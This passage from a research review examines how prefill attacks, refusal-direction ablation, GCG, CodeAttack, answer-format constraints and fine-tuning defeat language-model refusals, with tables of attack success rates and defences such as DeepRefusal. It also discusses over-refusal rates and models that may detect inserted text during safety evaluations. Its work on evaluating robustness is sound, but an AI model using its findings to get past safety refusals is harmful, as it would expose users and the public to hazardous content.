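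In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched the label of the full reply for 81% of 180 replies, and for 97% of those whose margin was more than 3 from zero. It matched for only 70% of ablated replies, because ablation had pushed most margins close to zero. The margin is therefore least reliable after ablation, the intervention it is meant to evaluate. Burdisso and colleagues, like Arditi and colleagues before them, used it more cautiously, to choose a direction quickly before scoring full replies.

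A first-token measure is even harder to use in a prefill test. The tester has already chosen the first token, and the first one the model generates comes in the middle of a sentence. After "Sure, here is", the word "I" is unlikely whether or not the model is about to refuse.

### Answer formats that suppress refusal

A required answer format can suppress refusal without any affirmative prefill. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP in open-ended and multiple-choice form. When instructed to answer with one letter, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form.

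The researchers then varied the prompt to find out which part mattered. They used 154 questions that Llama had refused in most open-ended attempts but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Every version included the question, the four options and the cue "Answer:". Adding the instruction to reply with only a letter lowered the probability of "I" as the first token from about 0.5 to about 0.05, and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Stating that the question was multiple choice, without the letter instruction, left the probability of "I" between 0.34 and 0.52. Three different wordings gave similar results, and so did moving the instruction between the system prompt and the user's message.

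This is good evidence that the format instruction causes the drop, because the hazardous content was the same throughout. Switching off attention heads also supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters were switched off, the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. But the increase was small and did not occur in Qwen3-8B.

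A prefill that opens a JSON record or a block of code also imposes a format, so it may lower refusals even if it doesn't contain any agreement to the request. Some chat templates also add forced text. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B's template starts every reply with an empty reasoning block, so the prefill depth is above zero even when the tester adds no prefill.

### Where the forced text comes from

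Testers usually take harmful prefills from another model, since the tested model would refuse to write them. The text may then differ from the tested model's own writing in style, and the model may find it very unlikely. A tester can measure this with the average surprisal of the $k$ forced tokens,

$$S = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the tested model gives each forced token $y_t$, given the request $x$ and the tokens before it. If every token in a 25-token prefill has a probability of 0.5, the model would write the whole prefill about once in 34 million replies. If every token has a probability of 0.1, it would do so once in $10^{25}$.

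A prefill the model is unlikely to write itself can still be a valid attack, because an attacker can force any text. Its low probability matters when researchers use the result to predict how the model would continue a harmful opening it had written itself. It can also distort comparisons between models, since the same prefill may be close to one model's usual style and far from another's.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, examined style by prefilling models with arguments about harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, and with the same arguments rephrased by other models. Rephrasing made the Claude models much more likely to identify the text as inserted. Across eight models, rephrasing had no consistent effect on whether the models went along with the text, although Gemini 3 Flash resisted rephrased openings 21 percentage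 points less often. Style may therefore matter less than content, but the experiment doesn't show whether this holds for harmful requests.

Prefill tests need a harmless prefill of equal length as a control, because any forced opening takes the model past the point where it would normally refuse. In Kwon's experiments, openings that began a fun fact or a poem suppressed refusals of harmful requests about as much as "Sure, here is" did. The model might still give instructions after one opening and write a harmless poem after another, so the control also needs a judge of harmful content.

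Suppose a model refuses a request 100% of the time with no prefill, 40% after 25 neutral tokens, and 10% after 25 harmful ones. The neutral text accounts for 60 points of the drop, and only the remaining 30 can be due to harmful content. If the tested model also assigns both texts about the same probability, surprisal can't easily explain those 30 points.

### Models that notice a prefill

A model may also detect that it didn't write the forced text. Wang and colleagues call this *prefill awareness* and treat it as a confound for safety evaluations.

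One study used questions about everyday preferences instead of harmful requests, because a refusal after a harmful prefill could be a reaction to the harm rather than to the tampering. It started with 1,527 questions and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. It then inserted text arguing for or against that answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply (about 25 words) or an earlier turn of the conversation.

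They measured two outcomes. *Detection* means the model, when asked afterwards, says some of its text was inserted. *Resistance* means its final answer goes against the inserted argument. When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text as inserted. It resisted 48.6% of insertions in its reasoning. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none.

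Detection and resistance often did not occur together. When the prefill came at the start of the reply, Opus 4.5 detected it but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted without detecting it in 12%. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between the two was only 0.08. Resistance depended mainly on whether the prefilled text opposed the model's preference, so models that resist may often be returning to their usual answer without recognizing any tampering.

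Detection also depended on how the researchers asked. Opus 4.5 was much more accurate when they let it reason or explained how prefills work. Some clues were artefacts of the test. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an unusual format in 97% of cases, mostly the visible reasoning tag the researchers had added.

Safety evaluations sometimes prefill a conversation in which the model has already begun to misbehave, to see whether it continues. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns in 88% of these conversations. The evaluation had no equivalent conversations written by Opus 4.5 itself, so the rate at which it wrongly disowns its own turns there is unknown. In a separate test that replaced turns in ordinary conversations, models told only to continue almost never mentioned the replacement.

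A model that stops misbehaving because it recognizes that it didn't write the prefilled text might continue if it had started the same behaviour itself. Wang and colleagues warn that developers could therefore overestimate the model's alignment. In a depth curve, this bias would raise $R(k)$ above the refusal rate that would follow a harmful opening the model had written itself.

The bias does not affect $R(k)$ as a measure of resistance to prefill attacks, because the model did not write the attacker's text either. A refusal that depends on noticing the insertion still stops the attack, at least until the attacker imitates the model's style better. The size of any effect on refusals is unknown, since the controlled experiments used harmless preferences. It is probably small for the open models used for most depth curves, because the open models in this study rarely detected insertions.

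### What to report

A report of either test should state:

- **Set-up:** the system prompt, chat template, required answer format and, for reasoning models, whether reasoning was on.
- **Prefill:** its source, length, position and average surprisal, with results for a harmless prefill of equal length.
- **Ablation:** how the researchers chose the direction, which layers and tokens they edited, and what control directions did.
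- **Generation:** the decoding method, the maximum length of a reply, the number of samples per request and the rule for combining them.
- **Judging:** the judge and its threshold, whether it read the forced text, and how often it agreed with people on a sample of these replies.
- **Results:** separate rates for refusals, harmful answers, deflections and incoherent replies, with the position of any late refusal.
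- **Prefill awareness:** how often the model identifies inserted text, and how often it wrongly flags its own.

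## Do the results predict robustness to other attacks?

Few attackers have any use for making a model begin its reply to a plainly worded request with "Sure, here is". Testers do this hoping the result will predict how well the model resists attacks nobody has tried yet, including those made through an ordinary chat window. Whether it does depends on how the other attack works.

### Two factors in a harmful answer

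Like the ordinary refusal rate $R(0)$, the chance of a harmful answer to a request $x$ is a weighted sum over the openings $o$ the model might choose:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_o P(o \mid x) \times P(\text{harm} \mid x, o).$$

Suppose a model starts each reply by either refusing or complying, and replies that start with a refusal are never harmful. If 1% of replies start by complying and 95% of those are harmful, then $0.01 \times 0.95 = 0.95\%$ of all replies are harmful. An attack that raises the chance of a complying start to 80% raises the total to 76%. If training then cuts the rate of harm after a complying start to 5%, the same attack succeeds 4% of the time.

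A prefill sets the first factor to 1 and measures the second, so the result should help predict attacks that work mainly by changing the opening. The clearest case is GCG, which usually searches for a suffix that makes an affirmative opening likely. Repeated sampling is another, since an attacker who draws many replies only has to wait for a rare opening. With 50 independent replies per request and no other attack, the invented model gives at least one harmful answer 38% of the time before training and 2.5% after it.

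The prediction fails if the attack also changes the second factor, the rate of harmful replies after a complying opening. Suppose an attacker disguises the request so well that the model doesn't recognize it as harmful. Nothing then triggers a refusal at any depth, and the rate may return to 95%, even though training cut it to 5% for plain requests. If the model opens compliantly 80% of the time, the attack again succeeds 76% of the time. Prefilling replies to plain requests can't reveal this weakness, because the model recognizes the harm in nearly all of them. A tester could prefill replies to disguised requests, but that would cover only the disguises the tester thought of.

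### Retraining against prefills

Qi and colleagues made the first serious test of this prediction in 2024, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. They retrained it to refuse partway through a harmful answer as well as at the start, then tried several attacks on the original and retrained models:

| Attack | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
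| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on an "obedient" identity | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a hidden trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The figures are attack success rates. The sampling attack generates replies under many settings of temperature and two similar parameters, then keeps the most harmful reply.

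All the attacks became less successful, so refusing after a harmful start helps against attacks that force no tokens. But the sum over openings predicts a larger improvement against GCG. The success of a 40-token prefill fell to about 8% of its original value. If GCG worked only by producing complying openings, and produced them as often in both models, its success on HEx-PHI should have fallen by the same proportion, from 36.5% to about 3%, but it fell only to 18.4%.

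One possible reason is that the researchers optimized the suffix separately for each model. Against the retrained model, the search may have found suffixes that did more than change the opening of the response. The suffix also stays in the context while the model writes, so it can weaken a later refusal as well as an early one. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the GCG tests used Llama-2's safety-focused system prompt and the prefill tests used an empty one.

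Fine-tuning attacks change the model's parameters, so they can change both factors. Qi and colleagues found that six training steps on harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and that its predictions shifted most over the first few tokens. With a penalty on large changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, the harmful-example attack succeeded 4.6% of the time instead of 88.9%. Part of that improvement came from starting the training gently; without the gentle start, the rate was 29.1%. This protection works only where the developer controls the fine-tuning, as on a hosted service.

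Training the model to refuse after a harmful start gave much less protection against deliberate fine-tuning. The small gain against the hidden trigger is also doubtful, because with a gentler start to training the attack worked 80.5% of the time on the original model and 83.6% on the retrained one. Accidental damage was easier to prevent: after fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, the original model gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time and the retrained model 2.1%.

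### Training against both interventions

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models against prefills and ablation together. The method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during fine-tuning and trains the model to refuse anyway. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply.

They argue that ablation can stand in for other attacks because they measured a model's activations and found that they point less strongly along the refusal direction on a jailbreak prompt than on the plain request. If jailbreaks generally work by weakening this component, then a model that can refuse without it should also resist unseen jailbreaks.

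The researchers tested DeepRefusal against three attacks not used in training: human-written jailbreak templates, GCG, and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task. The table gives each attack's success rate before and after DeepRefusal.

| Model | Human-written templates | CodeAttack | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% → 0.0% | 87.1% → 0.2% | 24.0% → 2.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 7.6% → 0.0% | 49.0% → 0.0% | 34.0% → 6.0% |
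| Gemma 7B | 10.6% → 0.0% | 89.6% → 0.0% | 46.0% → 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.8% → 1.5% | 86.5% → 73.5% | 82.0% → 8.0% |

Eleven of the twelve results are very good. The exception is CodeAttack on Mistral, which still succeeded 73.5% of the time, although prefills succeeded only 0.2% of the time on the same trained model. One would expect this if Mistral doesn't recognize the harm in a request written as code. Nobody checked this directly, for instance by asking the model whether the disguised request was harmful.

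The near-perfect CodeAttack results on the other three models also need a check, because a model could get them by refusing anything in CodeAttack's format, harmful or not. Xie and colleagues measured over-refusal on 200 ordinary harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but harmless requests in CodeAttack's format would have been a better control.

They also trained versions of Llama 3 8B with only one of the two ingredients, and these show more clearly how far one test predicts another:

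| Training | Prefill | Ablation | GCG | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 82.7% | 83.5% | 62.0% | 58.8% |
| With harmful prefills | 3.0% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| With ablation | 83.7% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Training against prefills barely helped against ablation, and training against ablation didn't help against prefills. So the two tests measure largely separate weaknesses, at least in this model. GCG still worked half the time when the model was trained against only one of the two attacks, and almost never when it was trained against both. Most of the protection against CodeAttack came from the ablation training.

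Another result in the same study counts against treating ablation as the better predictor of prompt attacks. When training removed the direction with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, ablation still broke the trained model 73.5% of the time, but CodeAttack succeeded only 0.8% of the time. There was a similar gap with latent adversarial training, an older defence that trains a model under disturbances to its activations. Ablation broke Llama 3 8B with that defence 91.0% of the time, while GCG succeeded 2.0% of the time and prefills never did.

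These gains came with more wrongful refusals. The wrongful refusal rate was 20.0% for the version trained with prefills alone, 28.5% for the combination, and 49.5% when training removed the direction everywhere. A model that refused every request would resist every attack in both tables, so attack success rates mean little without wrongful refusal rates.

### Training on the test

If a model has not been trained to refuse after a harmful start to its response, a prefill puts it in an unfamiliar situation, and a refusal suggests that its refusal behaviour is fairly general. Once the model has been trained on such examples, a good score mainly shows that the training worked on the cases it covered, and is weaker evidence about attacks nobody has tried.

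A developer who tracked only the prefill score for Llama 3 would have seen a large improvement and missed the model's increased vulnerability to GCG. Prefills succeeded 86.8% of the time on the model as Meta released it and 3.0% after refusal training with harmful prefills. Over the same training, GCG's success rate rose from 24.0% to 50.0%. The prefills used in training probably didn't cause the rise, because refusal training without them raised GCG's success rate to 62.0%.

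The same problem applies to ablation. DeepRefusal computes one refusal direction before training and removes it throughout training. On Llama-2, removing that direction from the trained model never produced a successful attack, but removing a new direction computed from the trained model let 36.9% of attacks succeed. Some of the robustness Llama-2 gained was evidently specific to the original direction.

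Xie and colleagues can answer part of this objection, because they tested well beyond their training set. On Llama 3, they removed refusal directions found by three other methods, including two based on the cones of Wollschläger and colleagues. Training reduced the success rate of these attacks from between 47% and 91% to at most 1.3%. They also tested harmful requests translated into five languages. The success rate fell from between 20% and 29% to below 1% in Llama 3, and to at most 6% in Mistral, which had been most vulnerable in French and Chinese.

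The translated requests and the three prompt attacks are stronger evidence about robustness to other attacks than the extra directions, which closely resemble the intervention used in training. None of these tests involves an attacker who studies the finished defence and designs an attack around it, though GCG comes closest if the search ran against each trained model. The result on the attack least like the training is therefore the most useful for predicting robustness to new attacks, and for Mistral that attack was CodeAttack.

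### Safety pretraining under ablation

DeepRefusal adds protection at the end of training. A developer could also build safety into pre-training, in the hope that refusal then depends on more than one direction. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this with published versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for ablating refusal directions.) The versions differ in their pre-training data:

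- unfiltered text
- only text that a classifier rated safe
- safe text, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones
- the same, plus tags that mark harmful material
- safe and rewritten text, plus dialogues in which a request meets a refusal
- all of these together

Each version answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts with and without ablation, and GPT-5 judged whether each reply was a refusal. Before ablation, the version with rewritten text but no tags or refusal dialogues refused the most harmful prompts. It lost many of those refusals under ablation, as did the versions with unfiltered or only filtered text. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues to the rewritten text helped more refusals survive ablation. The version with rewritten text, tags and refusal dialogues still refused most harmful prompts under ablation, and its behaviour changed the least.

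The ranking before ablation therefore predicted the ranking after it poorly, which is a good reason to run the test. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety training is harder to undo when it uses several kinds of data than when it relies on refusals alone. Their results fit the claim about using several kinds of data, but give little support to the comparison with refusals alone, because none of the pretraining versions relied only on refusal dialogues, and the one that combined them with rewritten text held up fairly well.

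It is also somewhat unclear what the ablation removed. The researchers say they centred the activations of harmful and harmless prompts on their separate averages, then took the direction of greatest remaining variation. This centring removes the difference between the two averages, which Arditi and colleagues use as the refusal direction. The remaining direction could reflect topic or length as easily as refusal. Ablating it did reduce refusals in several models, so it wasn't arbitrary, but it may have matched refusal better in some versions than in others.

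The result for Qwen3-14B strengthens this doubt. The model lost no refusals under ablation, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues removed most refusals from the smaller Qwen3-8B with a difference-in-means direction. The larger model may be more robust, but a poorly chosen direction would explain the result just as well. Testing whether adding the direction to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests would have helped to separate these explanations, both for Qwen3-14B and for the most durable SmolLM2 version.

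With 50 harmful prompts per version, small differences between neighbouring versions could be chance. The study also included no prompt attacks, so it can't show whether the versions that resisted ablation would also resist other attacks.

### Comparing attacks across many models

A more direct test of prediction is to run many attacks on many models and check whether the results correlate. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with five attacks that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or parameters. These attacks include neither prefilling nor single-direction ablation, so the study bears on these tests only by analogy.

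Most of the work concerned *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. The researchers took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to forget hazardous biology and measured how much of the lost test performance each attack recovered. Several kinds of tampering, such as disturbing the activations or fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to recover more performance in the versions where prompt attacks also recovered more. Fine-tuning on relevant material recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 versions. It also recovered at least as much as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the research team couldn't see, in 60 of the 65.

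Tampering results also modestly improved forecasts. A simple statistical model predicted the result of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when some could be tampering attacks. The 65 versions are less independent than they look, because 64 of them are successive snapshots from eight training runs.

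The evidence for refusals is much thinner. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found no clear and reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. Nine models are too few to rule one out. Tampering did correlate well with Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. But the ninth model was trained to comply with harmful requests, and one extreme case can produce much of a correlation among nine points.

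Fine-tuning also succeeded more often than most prompt attacks on these nine models, so it is a reasonably cautious test of robustness. Ablation is not as cautious a test, because GCG succeeded more often than ablation on Llama-2.

### What a surviving refusal is worth

If $S(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ and $A$ is the set of all attacks available to someone with a given kind of access, the worst case is

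$$W = \max_{a \in A} S(a).$$

Any attack a tester tries puts a lower limit on $W$. If a prefill succeeds 60% of the time, then $W$ is at least 60% for anyone who can prefill. A success rate of 1% is much less informative, because $W$ could still be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Che and colleagues make this point about prompt attacks, which no tester can search exhaustively because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

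A failed refusal is therefore stronger evidence than a successful one. It shows a weakness that anyone with the same access can use, while a successful refusal shows only that the model withstood the particular prefill text or ablated direction tested. Even the success rate of a single attack is uncertain when the sample is small. For example, an attack that succeeds 3% of the time would fail on all of 100 independent requests in about one of every 20 experiments.

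In two of Xie and colleagues' tests, the success of ablation depended heavily on which direction was removed. In Llama 3 defended with circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful activations, removing the direction computed from the defended model gave an attack success rate of 1.2%, while removing the one computed from the original model gave 48.0%. In Llama-2 with DeepRefusal, only the direction computed from the defended model worked. Testing only one of the two kinds of direction would therefore have made one of these models look robust. Reporting the highest success rate over several directions and prefills gives a better lower limit on how often attacks can succeed, but other attacks may still succeed more often.

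A refusal that survives an attack still rules out that attack, and it is better evidence of robustness when the attack is strong, the tester tried hard to break the model, and the developer didn't train against that attack. When a defense works well against varied attacks, as DeepRefusal did on Llama 3, an easy new attack is less likely but still possible.

### What attackers can do in practice

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can prefill its replies and edit its activations, so for these models both tests directly measure robustness to attacks that users can carry out. Research from 2026 found that prefill attacks still work widely against open-weight models. Users can also fine-tune these models, so passing both tests doesn't make a model safe from them. In Che and colleagues' experiments, at most 16 training steps undid every unlearning method that had left the model generally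 useful.

Access to prefilling on hosted services has changed quickly. An older page of Anthropic's developer documentation, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, promoted the feature. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic withdrew the feature when it launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and a prefill can also return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched that October. Anthropic is also retiring the models that accepted prefills. It scheduled Claude Sonnet 4, the model in Zhang and colleagues' depth test, for retirement in June 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the end of November. DeepSeek's documentation, by contrast, describes prefilling as a beta feature.

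Withdrawing prefilling stops users from guaranteeing a complying opening, but it doesn't change how likely the model is to keep complying after one. In the invented example, an attack that produced a complying opening in 80% of attempts succeeded in 76% of attempts, without the attacker writing any of the reply. A developer who withdraws prefilling from the public therefore still has a reason to run the test internally.

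Services can also constrain the start of a reply by requiring a format. Anthropic's structured outputs, for example, guarantee that a reply fits a format the user specifies. A format that required a single letter sharply reduced refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. We can't directly infer how Claude would behave, because it is a different model with different formats, but a tester could measure its refusals under structured outputs through the public interface.

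Xie and colleagues call ablation an unrealistically strong attack on a hosted model, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that we don't yet know how vulnerable closed models are to it. Resistance to ablation would matter if someone stole the model's parameters.

Many deployed systems also have filters that check the request or the reply separately from the model. A filter that caught 90% of harmful answers would reduce the 76% in the example to 7.6% if it caught this attack's answers at the same rate. It might not, because a disguise that fools the model could also fool the filter. Prefilling and ablation tests on the model alone would not measure how much a filter helps or where it fails.

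Filters can complicate scoring too. Anthropic's interface reports some refusals before any output and others partway through a reply, and gives a category such as biology for some of them. An outsider can't tell from a stopped reply alone whether the model ended it or another component interrupted it. On a service that accepts prefills, counting every such stop as the model's refusal could greatly overstate the model's own $R(k)$.
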